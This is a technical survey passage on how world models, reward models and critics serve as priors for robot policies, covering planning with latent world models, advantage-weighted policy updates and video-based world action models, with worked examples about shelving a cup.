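# World models, reward models and critics as prior knowledge for robot decision-making

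## World models, reward models and critics, and what it means to call them priors

In robot learning, a *policy* is the model that turns what a robot observes, and usually an instruction, into the robot's next movements. World models, reward models and critics are other learned models that can help choose those movements. A world model predicts how the robot's surroundings will change if it acts in a certain way. A reward model scores how well a task is going. A critic estimates how much long-run success to expect from a situation or from an action in it. Researchers often call these models *priors* because they give the robot knowledge before it has tried anything in its current situation. Researchers disagree about whether to use that knowledge in training the policy, in a simulator or when the robot chooses an action, though many systems of 2026 combine two or three of these approaches.

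### One decision and its vocabulary

A robot arm with a gripper has a cup on the table in front of it and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". At each moment the arm has an *observation* o, which consists of images from one or more cameras and readings of its own joint positions. Its policy π maps the observation and the instruction l to a probability distribution over actions a, and the robot draws one action from it. Most current policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements that lasts about a second. They do this because motion stays coherent within a chunk and small errors compound less, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026).

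A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that starts as a model pretrained on images and text and is then trained further on recorded robot movements. Examples include RT-2, OpenVLA and π0. Because of its pretraining, a VLA can respond to the word "shelf" even when its robot data contain few shelves.

Most policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot arm through the task, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded movements. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes three problems with this approach. The recordings must cover a wide range of kitchens, cups and shelves. A small error may take the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where its next error is likely to be larger. And because training measures only agreement with the demonstrator, the policy has no explicit way to improve on the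 demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and feedback, measures performance with a *reward*, a number r_t attached to each moment t. For the cup, the reward might be 1 once the cup stands on the shelf and 0 until then, though designers may also count time, energy or safety. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run of the policy, or *rollout*. The *value* V(o) is the average return expected from observation o onward if the robot keeps following the policy, and a critic is a network that learns to estimate it. Some critics also take a candidate action a as input, and their output is written Q(o, a).

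The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, compute it over N steps:

A(o_t, a_t) = E[ r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) ] − V(o_t)

E is the average over possible outcomes. The brackets contain the rewards of the next N steps plus the value of the state the robot then reaches, and the last term subtracts the value expected at the start.

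Suppose the reward is −1 for every second until the cup is on the shelf, so the value V is minus the expected number of seconds left. (Amin and colleagues train their critic on a scale of this kind, compressed to run from −1 to 0.) Before the arm moves, V is −20. Five seconds later the gripper holds the cup securely and V is −12. The advantage of those five seconds is −5 − 12 + 20 = 3, so the arm is three seconds ahead of its usual pace. If the cup had slipped and rolled away, leaving V at −24, the advantage would be −9. With a small N, the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's two estimates, while a large N gives more weight to what happened in that run, including luck.

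This notation treats a single observation as the whole situation, which Amin and colleagues concede is untrue in general. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the cup, the latest image contains less information about it than earlier images. Zhu therefore defines a policy on the whole history of observations and actions.

### Three models by what goes in and what comes out

A reward model can supply the r terms in the advantage formula, and a critic can supply the two V terms. A world model can supply the later observation o_{t+N}, which the robot could otherwise get only by acting.

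| Model | What goes in | What comes out | For the cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | observation, instruction | action chunk | move the gripper towards the handle |
| World model | present situation, candidate actions or an instruction | predicted future situations | the cup in the gripper, or the cup toppling |
| Reward model | images or video, instruction | score for what has happened | 60% done |
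| Critic | observation, sometimes a candidate action | expected future reward | about twelve seconds left |

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) does not count reward models and critics as world models on their own, because they summarise how useful a situation is and leave out how the world changes. For example, a critic's output of −12 doesn't indicate where a cup will be in twelve seconds. The paper also excludes *inverse dynamics models*, which infer the action that leads from one observation to the next, whereas a world model predicts what follows from an action.

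The distinction between reward models and critics is less clear. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a robotic reward model as a function that takes a task specification and some evidence of the robot's behaviour and returns a judgment, using a *foundation model* (a large general-purpose pretrained model). The paper sorts 114 such methods by the kind of judgment they return. Some judge whether the task has succeeded or will fail, some estimate how far along the task is, some judge which of two attempts is better, and a hybrid group returns several kinds of judgment. The remaining family, called temporal value, includes methods that estimate the expected return if a given policy continues from the current state, which is what a critic estimates.

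One way to tell a progress score from a value is to check whether it depends on which policy acts next. When the cup is held just above the shelf, the progress score is high whichever policy is in control, but the value is high only if the current policy usually lets go cleanly. A critic is therefore specific to a policy or a body of data, and goes out of date as the policy changes. Amin and colleagues first train theirs on human demonstrations, so that it reflects the demonstrators' results, and then retrain it on each new round of the robot's own attempts.

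### What counts as a world model

Hou and colleagues write a world model as

p(x_{t+1:t+H} | x_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l)

This is the probability of the next H situations, given the present situation x_t, the robot's next H actions and the instruction l. The situation x may be a camera image, a *latent* (a compressed numerical representation that a network learns), a set of physical quantities such as the cup's position and speed, or a list of facts such as "the cup is on the shelf". A predictor counts as a world model if it captures how the future depends on the robot's actions, in a form that supports control, planning, simulation, evaluation or generating training data. Hou and colleagues add that generating plausible images or video is not enough.

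A robot may have to choose between two candidate action chunks, one that closes the gripper on a cup's handle and one that closes it two centimetres short. A video generator that is insensitive to the difference could produce the same plausible video for both, with the cup rising smoothly to the shelf. The robot could not tell from these videos which chunk works. Such failures are known in practice. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) reports that a model may keep the scene intact and show believable arm motion yet miss whether the gripper touches the object. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) describes videos in which the arm departs from the commanded motion, misses the target object or confuses grasping with release. Both papers introduce models designed to fix these faults, so there was some incentive to emphasize them. But Wang and colleagues, who have no model of their own to promote, also describe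 convincing predictions in which contact fails or objects do not persist as they should.

Hou and colleagues count an instruction as a kind of action, so a generator that receives only the text "put the cup on the shelf" can still qualify as what they call a passive world model. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the system to support comparisons between interventions, such as pushing the cup and lifting it. Under this definition, a passive generator qualifies only once someone adapts it, or builds it into a larger system, to assess the consequences of robot actions.

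Other researchers use the term differently. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects several usages. NVIDIA uses it for a model that learns an environment's dynamics from many kinds of data and generates video. Danijar Hafner's work on the Dreamer agents emphasises action-conditioned prediction, of latents instead of pixels, and Yann LeCun also stresses abstract states. Elsewhere the term means a learned simulator in which a policy can practise, a predictive module inside a policy, or only a training objective. Wang and colleagues separate this last case because some systems benefit mostly from learning to predict during training and need no prediction when the robot acts.

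Zhu's definition is the widest, covering any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes, divides the field by output. Renderers output pixels for people to view. Simulators output the state of the world, with geometry and physics that a program can compute on. Planners output actions. A VLA is a planner in this scheme and therefore a world model, whereas Wang and colleagues do not count a policy as a world model if it makes no explicit prediction.

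Either usage is legitimate, but the question of whether prediction helps a robot act is meaningful only under the narrower one, because it has no content if every policy is already a world model. In the narrower sense, a world model takes a situation and an action or instruction and predicts the consequences.

The underlying idea is much older than the networks. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. He compared this to bridge design, which spares the engineer from building each bridge in turn and sending a train over it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved that the simplest of the regulators that keep a system's outcomes least variable must respond to the system's states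 through a fixed mapping, which they called a model. A model in this sense involves no prediction, and the theorem allows equally good regulators that are needlessly complicated and model nothing. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, doubt that the theorem extends easily beyond its original setting. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial.

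*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that extracts an approximation of that model from the agent's policy. A broadly capable VLA would therefore already contain a world model. The theorem does not settle whether training a separate world model is a faster way to reach that level of capability, and it has little bearing on a policy that does only a handful of tasks well.

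Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularized the phrase "world model" with their paper *World Models*. Their agent had one network that compressed each frame of a video game into 32 numbers, a second that predicted the next compressed frame from the current one and the action, and a controller with 867 parameters that chose the action. They trained the first two networks on 10,000 random runs of a car-racing game, without using any reward. The controller averaged 632 points (with a spread of 251) when it had only the compressed frame, and 906 (with a spread of 21) when it also had the predictor's internal state. The game counts as solved at 900. The controller did not simulate future frames while driving, so the improvement came from the features the predictor had learned. In a second experiment, with a game based on the shooter Doom, they trained a controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation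 of the game and then transferred it to the real game.

### Two senses of "prior"

Loosely, a prior is any knowledge the robot has before it attempts a task. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) name three in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*. A policy prior suggests what to do, a value prior scores how close the current state is to the goal, and a success-reward prior returns 1 if the task has succeeded and 0 if not. On a real robot arm, the team used GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, to write short programs that served as the policy prior and to judge success from the final image. The value prior was VIP, a pretrained model that compares the current image with a goal image.

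All three priors feed one *actor-critic* algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions while a critic learns from the results. The reward includes the success verdict multiplied by 100 and the term γM(s′) − M(s), which rewards a rise in the value prior M from one step to the next. Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is a discount of 0.99. A penalty keeps the actor close to the policy prior, and the actor also imitates its own successful runs. When the robot acts, the actor and the policy prior each propose an action, and the robot executes the one with the higher critic score.

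Errors in the three priors have different effects. The value term belongs to a class of bonuses that provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, so a poor value prior only slows learning. The policy prior introduces a bias, which Ye and colleagues bound. A wrong success verdict changes the task itself, so the success judge's accuracy matters most. In a check of twenty runs per task, GPT-4V made no mistakes on four of the five tasks, but it had a false-positive rate of 25% on the fifth, watering plants.

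After at most an hour of practice on each of five tasks, the robot succeeded in 86% of its trials, compared with 22% for the GPT-4V programs alone and none for standard reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards. Each task had only ten trials, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. These results don't show how much each prior contributed, so Ye and colleagues removed or degraded parts of the method in simulation. They had to use the simulator's correct success signal there because GPT-4V often failed to recognise success.

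The strict sense comes from statistics, where a prior is a probability distribution that later evidence reweights. In robot learning the distribution is the old policy and the evidence is the advantage:

new policy(a|o) ∝ old policy(a|o) · exp(A(o,a)/β)

The sign ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every action and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives exactly the policy that maximises expected advantage minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) contains the derivation. Setting the derivative to zero for each action makes the logarithm of the new probability equal to the logarithm of the old one plus A/β plus a constant, which is chosen to make the probabilities add up to one.

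Suppose the policy has three ways of grasping the cup. The exponential factors for β = 0.2 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities.

| Grasp | Old probability | Advantage | New, β = 0.2 | New, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around the body | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
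| By the rim | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| By the handle | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

(Strictly, advantages should average zero under the old policy, and these average 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from each would change nothing, because the division by the total cancels any constant.)

The handle has the highest advantage, yet with β = 0.2 the rim comes out ahead, because the old policy chose the rim three times as often. The handle overtakes it only when β falls below about 0.18, and at β = 0.05 it has roughly 95% of the probability. As β grows the new policy approaches the old one. In the words of *OGPO* (2026), a paper on training policies of this kind, β controls "how sharply the update concentrates" on actions with a high advantage. (Amin and colleagues also use a related formula, for policies that take the advantage as an input, in which β is an exponent and a *larger* value sharpens.)

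In effect, β sets how far to trust the advantage estimates. If they are right, the expected advantage in this example rises from 0.10 under the old policy to 0.21 with β = 0.2, but only to 0.12 with β = 1. Now suppose the critic is wrong about the handle, which is loose and has a true advantage of −0.4. The old policy then has an expected advantage of 0.02. The new policy has 0.01 with β = 1, a negligible loss, but −0.06 with β = 0.2, which is worse than not updating at all.

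The prior also sets a limit that changing β cannot remove, because a grasp with zero probability under the old policy stays at zero, however good it is. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) learns its prior from recorded behaviour. Staying close to that prior discourages actions that the data never contained, but it can also tie the new policy to mediocre behaviour, so the paper uses a second prior that gives more weight to the better parts of the recordings. A large network cannot store a table of probabilities, so *Advantage-Weighted Regression* turns the formula into ordinary imitation in which each recorded action is weighted in proportion to exp(A/β). With β = 0.2, a recorded handle grasp would count 7.4 times as much as a grasp around the body.

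In the strict sense, then, the prior is a policy. Critics, reward models and world models help to estimate A, so they are priors only loosely. The policy prior of Ye and colleagues is a prior in both senses. Their actor is trained to imitate successful runs and to maximise the critic's score minus a penalty for diverging from that prior. Without the imitation term, an actor that could represent any policy would arrive at exactly this formula, with Q in place of A. A video-prediction model can also become a prior in the strict sense, once further training makes it output actions along with images.

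### Five positions on where the knowledge should work

Some researchers have the robot use a learned model to predict the outcomes of several candidate actions, then execute the one with the best predicted outcome. Others turn a video-prediction model into the policy itself, a *world action model*, because they think a network that can predict how a scene unfolds already has much of what it needs to act in it. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, stress that such a policy need not contain a separate world model when it runs. A third view, held by Amin and colleagues, is that a robot should learn which actions are good from its own trials, with people correcting it along the way. A fourth group wants one general-purpose reward model that can judge any task from video and an instruction, so that engineers do not have to write a new reward for each task.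 *RoboReward* (2026) pursues this aim but reports that current vision-language models judge robot behaviour far less well than they judge text or images. A fifth group wants policies to practise and be tested in a learned simulator, because real trials are slow and sometimes break things.

A robot can use a world model, a reward model and a critic together. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) describes a system that predicts the result of a candidate action chunk in latent space, scores the predicted steps with a small reward network trained to copy an existing reward model, and adds a critic's estimate of the return after the last predicted step. This is the sum inside the brackets of the advantage formula, computed before the arm moves. Cosmos Policy, which Hou and colleagues review, instead uses a single video model to output actions, future states and values together. The robot can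 either execute the action directly or first use the predicted states and values to rank several candidates.

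## Planning with a learned model of consequences

A robot that runs on a policy alone needs to have trained on something like its current task. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that preparing a robot for every task and place in advance is neither feasible nor efficient. They propose training a world model once and having the robot use it to plan its movements when given a goal. Yann LeCun, a co-author of that paper, had set out the wider programme in a 2022 position paper. The V-JEPA 2 team at Meta, which also included LeCun, later tested this approach on real robot arms.

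A learned world model is appealing mainly because the consequences of an action don't depend on the robot's task. A hard push at the rim topples a cup whether the robot is meant to shelve it, fill it or throw it away. The same model should therefore work for any goal, whereas a critic needs new training when the task changes.

The argument is stronger for new goals than for new objects. In PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a given pose, DINO-WM reached randomly chosen goals in 90% of 50 trials. A version trained on four block shapes and tested on two others succeeded in 34% of trials, although the best competing model reached only 18%. DINO-WM also needs a lot of data. Its success rate on PushT was 8% with 200 recorded runs, 48% with 1,000, and 92% with 18,500.

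### The planning loop

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 choose a movement in nearly the same way.

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a latent z₀, and a picture of the desired result into a latent z_g.
2. The planner draws N action sequences, each T steps long, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the latent that would follow, one step at a time.
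4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the final predicted latent and z_g.
5. It keeps the K best sequences, moves the centre and spread of the distribution to match them, and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds it stops.
6. The robot executes the first action, or the first few.
7. The camera takes a new image and everything starts again.

Control engineers call the whole loop *model predictive control*, and steps 2 to 5 are the *cross-entropy method*. The quantity to minimise is

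C(a₀, …, a_{T−1}) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², where ẑ₀ = z₀ and ẑ_{t+1} = p(ẑ_t, a_t)

Here p is the world model and ẑ is a predicted latent. V-JEPA 2 adds up absolute differences instead of squares.

Suppose the gripper has to move 7 cm to the right to reach the cup's handle, and the only choice is how far to move. The planner starts with a distribution centred on 0 with a spread of 5 cm, and draws −6, −2, 1, 3, 5 and 8. If the world model is accurate, the three best candidates are 3, 5 and 8, which have a mean of 5.3 and a spread of 2.1. The planner draws again from a distribution with that mean and spread, and might get 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5 and 8.5. The best three of these have a mean of 7.3 and a spread of 1.0, so after two rounds the search is centred within 0.3 cm of the target. The planner does this by scoring guesses, without a formula for the right answer.

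Replanning from new observations during execution raised DINO-WM's success rate in a simulated maze from 80% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues also tried optimizing actions by gradient descent on the cost, which is possible because the world model is a differentiable network. This succeeded in 28% of trials on PushT, against 86% for the cross-entropy method without replanning.

### Predicting latents instead of images

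The world model in this loop predicts latents instead of images. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-JEPA 2* that a model trained to predict pixels has to model details that are unpredictable and that robots don't need, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. They use LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts the latent of the future image from the latent of the present one. The model can then ignore unpredictable detail and represent more useful information, such as the path of a moving object.

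If the encoder and predictor learn together, they can *collapse*, mapping all images to the same latent, which makes every prediction perfect but useless. DINO-WM avoids this by using a frozen encoder from DINOv2, a pretrained image model. V-JEPA 2 instead computes its prediction targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a smaller model, pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian distribution so that they can't all be the same.

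Some direct evidence supports leaving pixels out. When Zhou and colleagues also trained their predictor to reconstruct images, success on PushT fell from 92% to 80%. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a probing study in which the prediction objective, not reconstruction, made a video model's latents informative about actions. But a latent can leave out too much. PushT success was 90% with a separate DINOv2 vector for each small image patch, but 44% with a single vector for the whole image. Presumably the single vector loses the block's exact position and angle, which the task depends on.

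### A critic for the steps beyond the horizon

Distance to a goal works badly when the goal is far away. If a plan covers one second and shelving the cup takes twenty, no candidate ends with the cup on the shelf. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, handle this by adding a critic's estimate at the last simulated step. Their planner maximises

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^{H−1}R(z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H)

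R is a learned reward, Q the critic, H the number of simulated steps and γ a discount slightly below 1. Suppose a robot needs twenty seconds to put a cup on a shelf, and the reward is 1 only once the cup is there. Every R term in a one-second plan is then zero, so all candidate plans tie. If the critic gives 0.8 to a firm grip on the handle and 0.3 to a toppled cup, the planner can prefer plans that end in a firm grip. It can then simulate one second and still take the other nineteen into account, as long as the critic's values are accurate.

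The world model, reward model and critic learn together from the robot's experience. Training matches the predicted next latent to the encoder's latent for the observation that followed, fits the reward model to the observed reward, and fits the critic to that reward plus the critic's own estimate one step later. Because a critic that learns from its own estimates can come to overestimate, TD-MPC2 trains five critics and uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random. TD-MPC2 does not reconstruct images, and its latents keep information that helps predict outcomes. A small policy also learns to choose the action the critic rates highest, and it supplies some of the planner's candidates.

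TD-MPC2 beat earlier methods across 104 simulated tasks, from walking humanoids to picking up objects, using the same training settings for all of them. A single agent trained on 80 tasks improved steadily with size, from a score of 16 out of 100 with one million parameters to 71 with 317 million. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

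With a critic, the same model can no longer be used for every goal, because R and Q are specific to particular tasks. An unfamiliar task needs more training, although an agent already trained on 70 tasks did about twice as well on new ones as an agent trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 without rewards and gave it goal images, it failed every trial on the four tasks that they scored by success rate. TD-MPC2 was not designed for that test, but the result shows how much its learning depends on rewards.

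### V-JEPA 2 on real arms

Assran and colleagues trained their model in two stages because video is plentiful and robot data are scarce. In the first stage, an encoder with about a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latents of hidden parts of each clip. The videos have no action labels, so after this stage the model could predict missing parts of a scene but not what would happen if a robot moved left.

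In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC (action-conditioned). They trained it on under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a common research robot, from the public Droid dataset, using four-second clips at four frames a second. For each frame, the predictor received the image's latent, the gripper's position, angle and opening, and the change in those quantities by the next frame, which served as the action. It was trained to predict the next frame's latent, and also to predict two steps ahead from its own output. Training used no labels for the robot's goal or its success, so failed attempts were as useful as successful ones.

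The team then ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with one ordinary camera and no further training. They compared it with Octo, an open VLA from 2024, which they had trained further on all of Droid to follow goal images. Each figure is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
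| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Getting this far in an unfamiliar room with 62 hours of robot data is impressive, though Octo is weak by the standards of 2026. Oddly, the table shows that the robot picked up and placed the box far more often than it grasped the box in the separate grasping test, so that test must have been harder in some way.

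In the pick-and-place trials, the robot received three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It pursued them for four, ten and four steps respectively. In the timed experiment, the planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. Such a planner picks whichever action brings the scene closer to the goal image in one step. Moving an empty gripper towards a cup does little to make the scene resemble a cup on a shelf, so a person had to break the task into stages and supply an image of each, while the model supplied the movements within them.

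V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose one action on a single graphics card, testing 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. At that rate, eighteen steps take nearly five minutes. Assran and colleagues ran the same search with NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to robot actions, and it took four minutes per action with only 80 candidates per round. With 800, it would have taken about 40 minutes. In the same laboratory, Cosmos reached target positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% with the cup and 50% with the box. Prediction quality and the number of candidates a model can test in the available time both matter on a robot, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

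The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, because it had to infer from the image which way "left" was for the robot, often with the robot's base out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

### Where the candidates come from

V-JEPA 2-AC starts each search from a Gaussian centred on no movement, which contains no knowledge of the task. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that the world model already contains better guesses. They left their world model, LeWorldModel, unchanged and trained a small network to propose an action sequence from the latents of the present and goal images, along with a measure of the network's own uncertainty. This proposal is a prior in the strict sense, and the world model's predictions are the evidence that reweights it.

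PRISM multiplies the proposal by the planner's default distribution, so the search starts at the average of their centres, each weighted by one over its squared spread. If the default is centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and the network proposes 1 with a spread of 0.5, the weights are 1 and 4 and the search starts at 0.8. If the proposal is less certain, with a spread of 3, the search starts at 0.1, almost as if there were no proposal.

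On four simulated tasks (PushT, moving a cube, crossing between two rooms, and posing a two-jointed arm), PRISM raised the success rate by 11.8 to 35.4 percentage points over the same planner without a proposal. With 32 candidates per round, it beat the plain planner with 128 on every task, so a good starting point helped more than quadrupling the samples. On PushT, refining the proposal with the world model raised the success rate to 81%, from 28% when the proposal was executed directly.

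The safeguard against bad proposals is incomplete. When Wang, Xia and colleagues replaced the action labels in a quarter of the cube task's training runs with random ones, success fell from 83% to 53%, close to the 48% achieved by planning without proposals. On real robots the gains were small and could easily be due to chance. Successes rose from 10 to 14 in 40 trials of block-pushing and from 12 to 18 for moving a cube.

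A VLA can also supply the candidates. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) uses the VLA Octo to propose action chunks for a *Monte Carlo tree search*, the search method used in the Go program AlphaGo. The root of the tree is the current situation, and each branch is a candidate chunk. The search extends the branches with the best scores. A branch's score combines Octo's preference for the chunk, adjusted for how often the search has already tried it, with a learned value of the situation the chunk leads to. The value network takes Octo's internal features as input.

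This system has no learned world model. It plans with the simulator of LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks, and was tested in that same simulator. The planner therefore never mispredicts, and the results indicate what search can add under ideal conditions. Octo alone succeeded in 60.2% of episodes, and adding a tree search without a learned value raised this to 87.4%. The learned value added nothing when the search had ten minutes per episode. With thirty minutes, it raised the success rate from 88.4% to 91.6%, which is suggestive over 500 episodes but not conclusive. In the hardest cases, the search ran out of time before choosing its first chunk, because all the early branches were far from success and the value network scored them all near zero. A critic can replace steps that the planner did not simulate only if it can distinguish between such early situations.

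### Search time and goal images

Much of the delay comes from the size of the latents. V-JEPA 2 represents an image with 256 patches of 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers, while LeWorldModel uses 192. PRISM's planner, running on LeWorldModel, evaluated 30 rounds of 128 candidates in about 0.21 seconds, and it replanned every half second on the real Franka arm. A compact model can therefore make search fast enough to use, although the success rate on that arm was only 35%.

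Other work shortens the search. Gao and Xu's *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once instead of step by step. In its set-up, which differs from PRISM's, this cut planning time from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds and raised the success rate. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a successor to V-JEPA 2's planner, trains separate world models for long and short time spans. The long-range model's predictions become intermediate goals for the short-range model, replacing the hand-picked images. On a real Franka arm, this method completed pick-and-place from a single goal image in 70% of trials, while single-level planning never succeeded. In simulation, it needed up to three times less computation.

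In *World-Value-Action Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that searching over raw actions is the wrong approach for long tasks. If only one action in ten is feasible at each step, only one random five-step sequence in 100,000 is feasible. They prove more generally that the share of feasible sequences shrinks exponentially with length. In their method, which they call implicit planning, the system searches over the random noise from which a video model generates predicted futures. Because the video model has learned from real behaviour, most of what it generates should be feasible. A value network scores each predicted future, and the system shifts the noise distribution towards the noise that produced the best ones. After three rounds, another network turns the result into movements.

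The proof compares the method with uniformly random actions, which a planner like PRISM's does not use, and assumes that the video model mostly generates feasible futures. It explains why random search fails on long tasks, but not why searching over noise should beat searching from a good proposal. On LIBERO, planning raised the average success rate from 96.4% to 98.1%. Drawing the same number of futures in one batch and taking the best gave 97.2%, so refining the search accounts for about half of the gain. On real two-armed tasks, the system succeeded in 75.6% of trials, against 35.6% for a similar model without planning, but the two systems differ in other ways too.

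Each call to the search takes 7.9 seconds and produces eight movement steps, or about one step per second. When the system skips planning, a call takes 0.9 seconds. Li and colleagues recommend the search for slow, long tasks and not for quick reactions.

Needing a goal image may be the harder problem. To shelve a cup, the robot would need a picture of that cup on that shelf, taken from its own camera, before putting it there. The distance to that picture is also a crude measure of progress, since it may count a chair that somebody has moved in the meantime. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) objects that researchers have so far written this distance by hand after training JEPA world models. Its own model learns the score during training and also accepts an instruction. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (October 2026) still lists slow planning and the need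 for a goal as problems to solve in its own system.

Li and colleagues' system needs only an instruction to specify the goal, such as a request to open a drawer and put an object inside. The distance between an instruction and a predicted scene can't be measured directly, so they trained a value network on rewards from recorded tasks to judge whether the scene satisfies the instruction. For the real robot, they trained a separate model for each task, with about 300 demonstrations each for the drawer and bowl tasks and 2,000 for flattening a towel.

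## Turning a video-prediction model into the robot's policy

A robot that plans by search has to test many candidate movements and usually needs an image of the goal. With a video generator that accepts text, it can avoid both. Given the current camera image and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", the generator can produce a clip of an arm doing so, and the robot then only has to work out the movements that would reproduce the clip. World action models (WAMs) build the policy on such a generator and train it to output actions along with future images.

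Their best-known advocate is Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at NVIDIA. *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) describes his talk at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* conference on 20 April 2026. Fan argued that most of a VLA's parameters serve language, so "LVA" would be a better name, and that VLAs are good at nouns and poor at verbs. For instance, an early VLA could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because its pretraining covered the singer and its robot data covered moving cans. He ended by declaring VLAs dead and world action models their successors.

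His case depends on what each kind of pretraining data contains. VLAs start mostly from still images paired with text, whereas a web video of somebody making tea shows a hand closing on a cup and the cup rising with the hand. Harvard researcher Yilun Du says in John's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (2026) that "language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves". Recordings of people steering robots would be better still, but Fan said that in practice each robot yields only about three hours of them per day.

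NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes an informal test of what video pretraining alone can do. Veo 3.1, Google's video generator, received one frame of a robot arm beside a toaster and a request for a clip in which the arm pushes the lever and then picks up an orange. The arm moved smoothly to the right objects in the right order, but the lever never went fully down, and the two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. This was a single attempt, but it shows the sort of error that further training on robot data has to remove.

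### First the future, then the action

Write o for the observation, l for the instruction, v for a video of the next second or two and a for the action chunk. Then

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, l, v) dv

The first factor is the video generator. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which here infers actions from the generated video. The integral sums the product of the two over all possible videos.

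Suppose the generator assigns probability 0.7 to videos in which the gripper takes the cup by the handle and 0.3 to videos in which it takes the rim. The inverse dynamics model outputs a handle grasp 95% of the time given a handle video and 5% of the time given a rim video. The probability of a handle grasp is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. The robot doesn't have to compute the integral over videos, because drawing one video and then one action given that video produces handle grasps 68% of the time.

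The equation holds for any policy, by the rules of probability, so it isn't evidence that WAMs work better, but it does split the learning problem in two. A model can learn the first factor from any captioned video and needs recorded actions only for the second. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) also drops the instruction from the second factor. If the video already shows the cup going to the shelf, the instruction adds nothing about how to move the joints. Inverse dynamics is therefore a narrower problem than going from words to movements, and recordings of almost any motion can help train it.

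UniPi used this two-stage design in 2023, but it required training a video generator from scratch, which few robotics laboratories could afford. Later teams could start from open models such as Alibaba's Wan. Ant Group's LingBot-VA adapts a five-billion-parameter version of Wan using 16,000 hours of robot recordings.

### Denoising video and actions together

The second design produces the video and the actions in one process. Most current video generators work by *denoising*. In training, the developers blend a recorded clip with random noise, and the network learns to tell from the blend in which direction the clean clip lies. DreamZero, the system that Ye, Ge and colleagues built, does this for video latents and movements at once:

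z_t = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀

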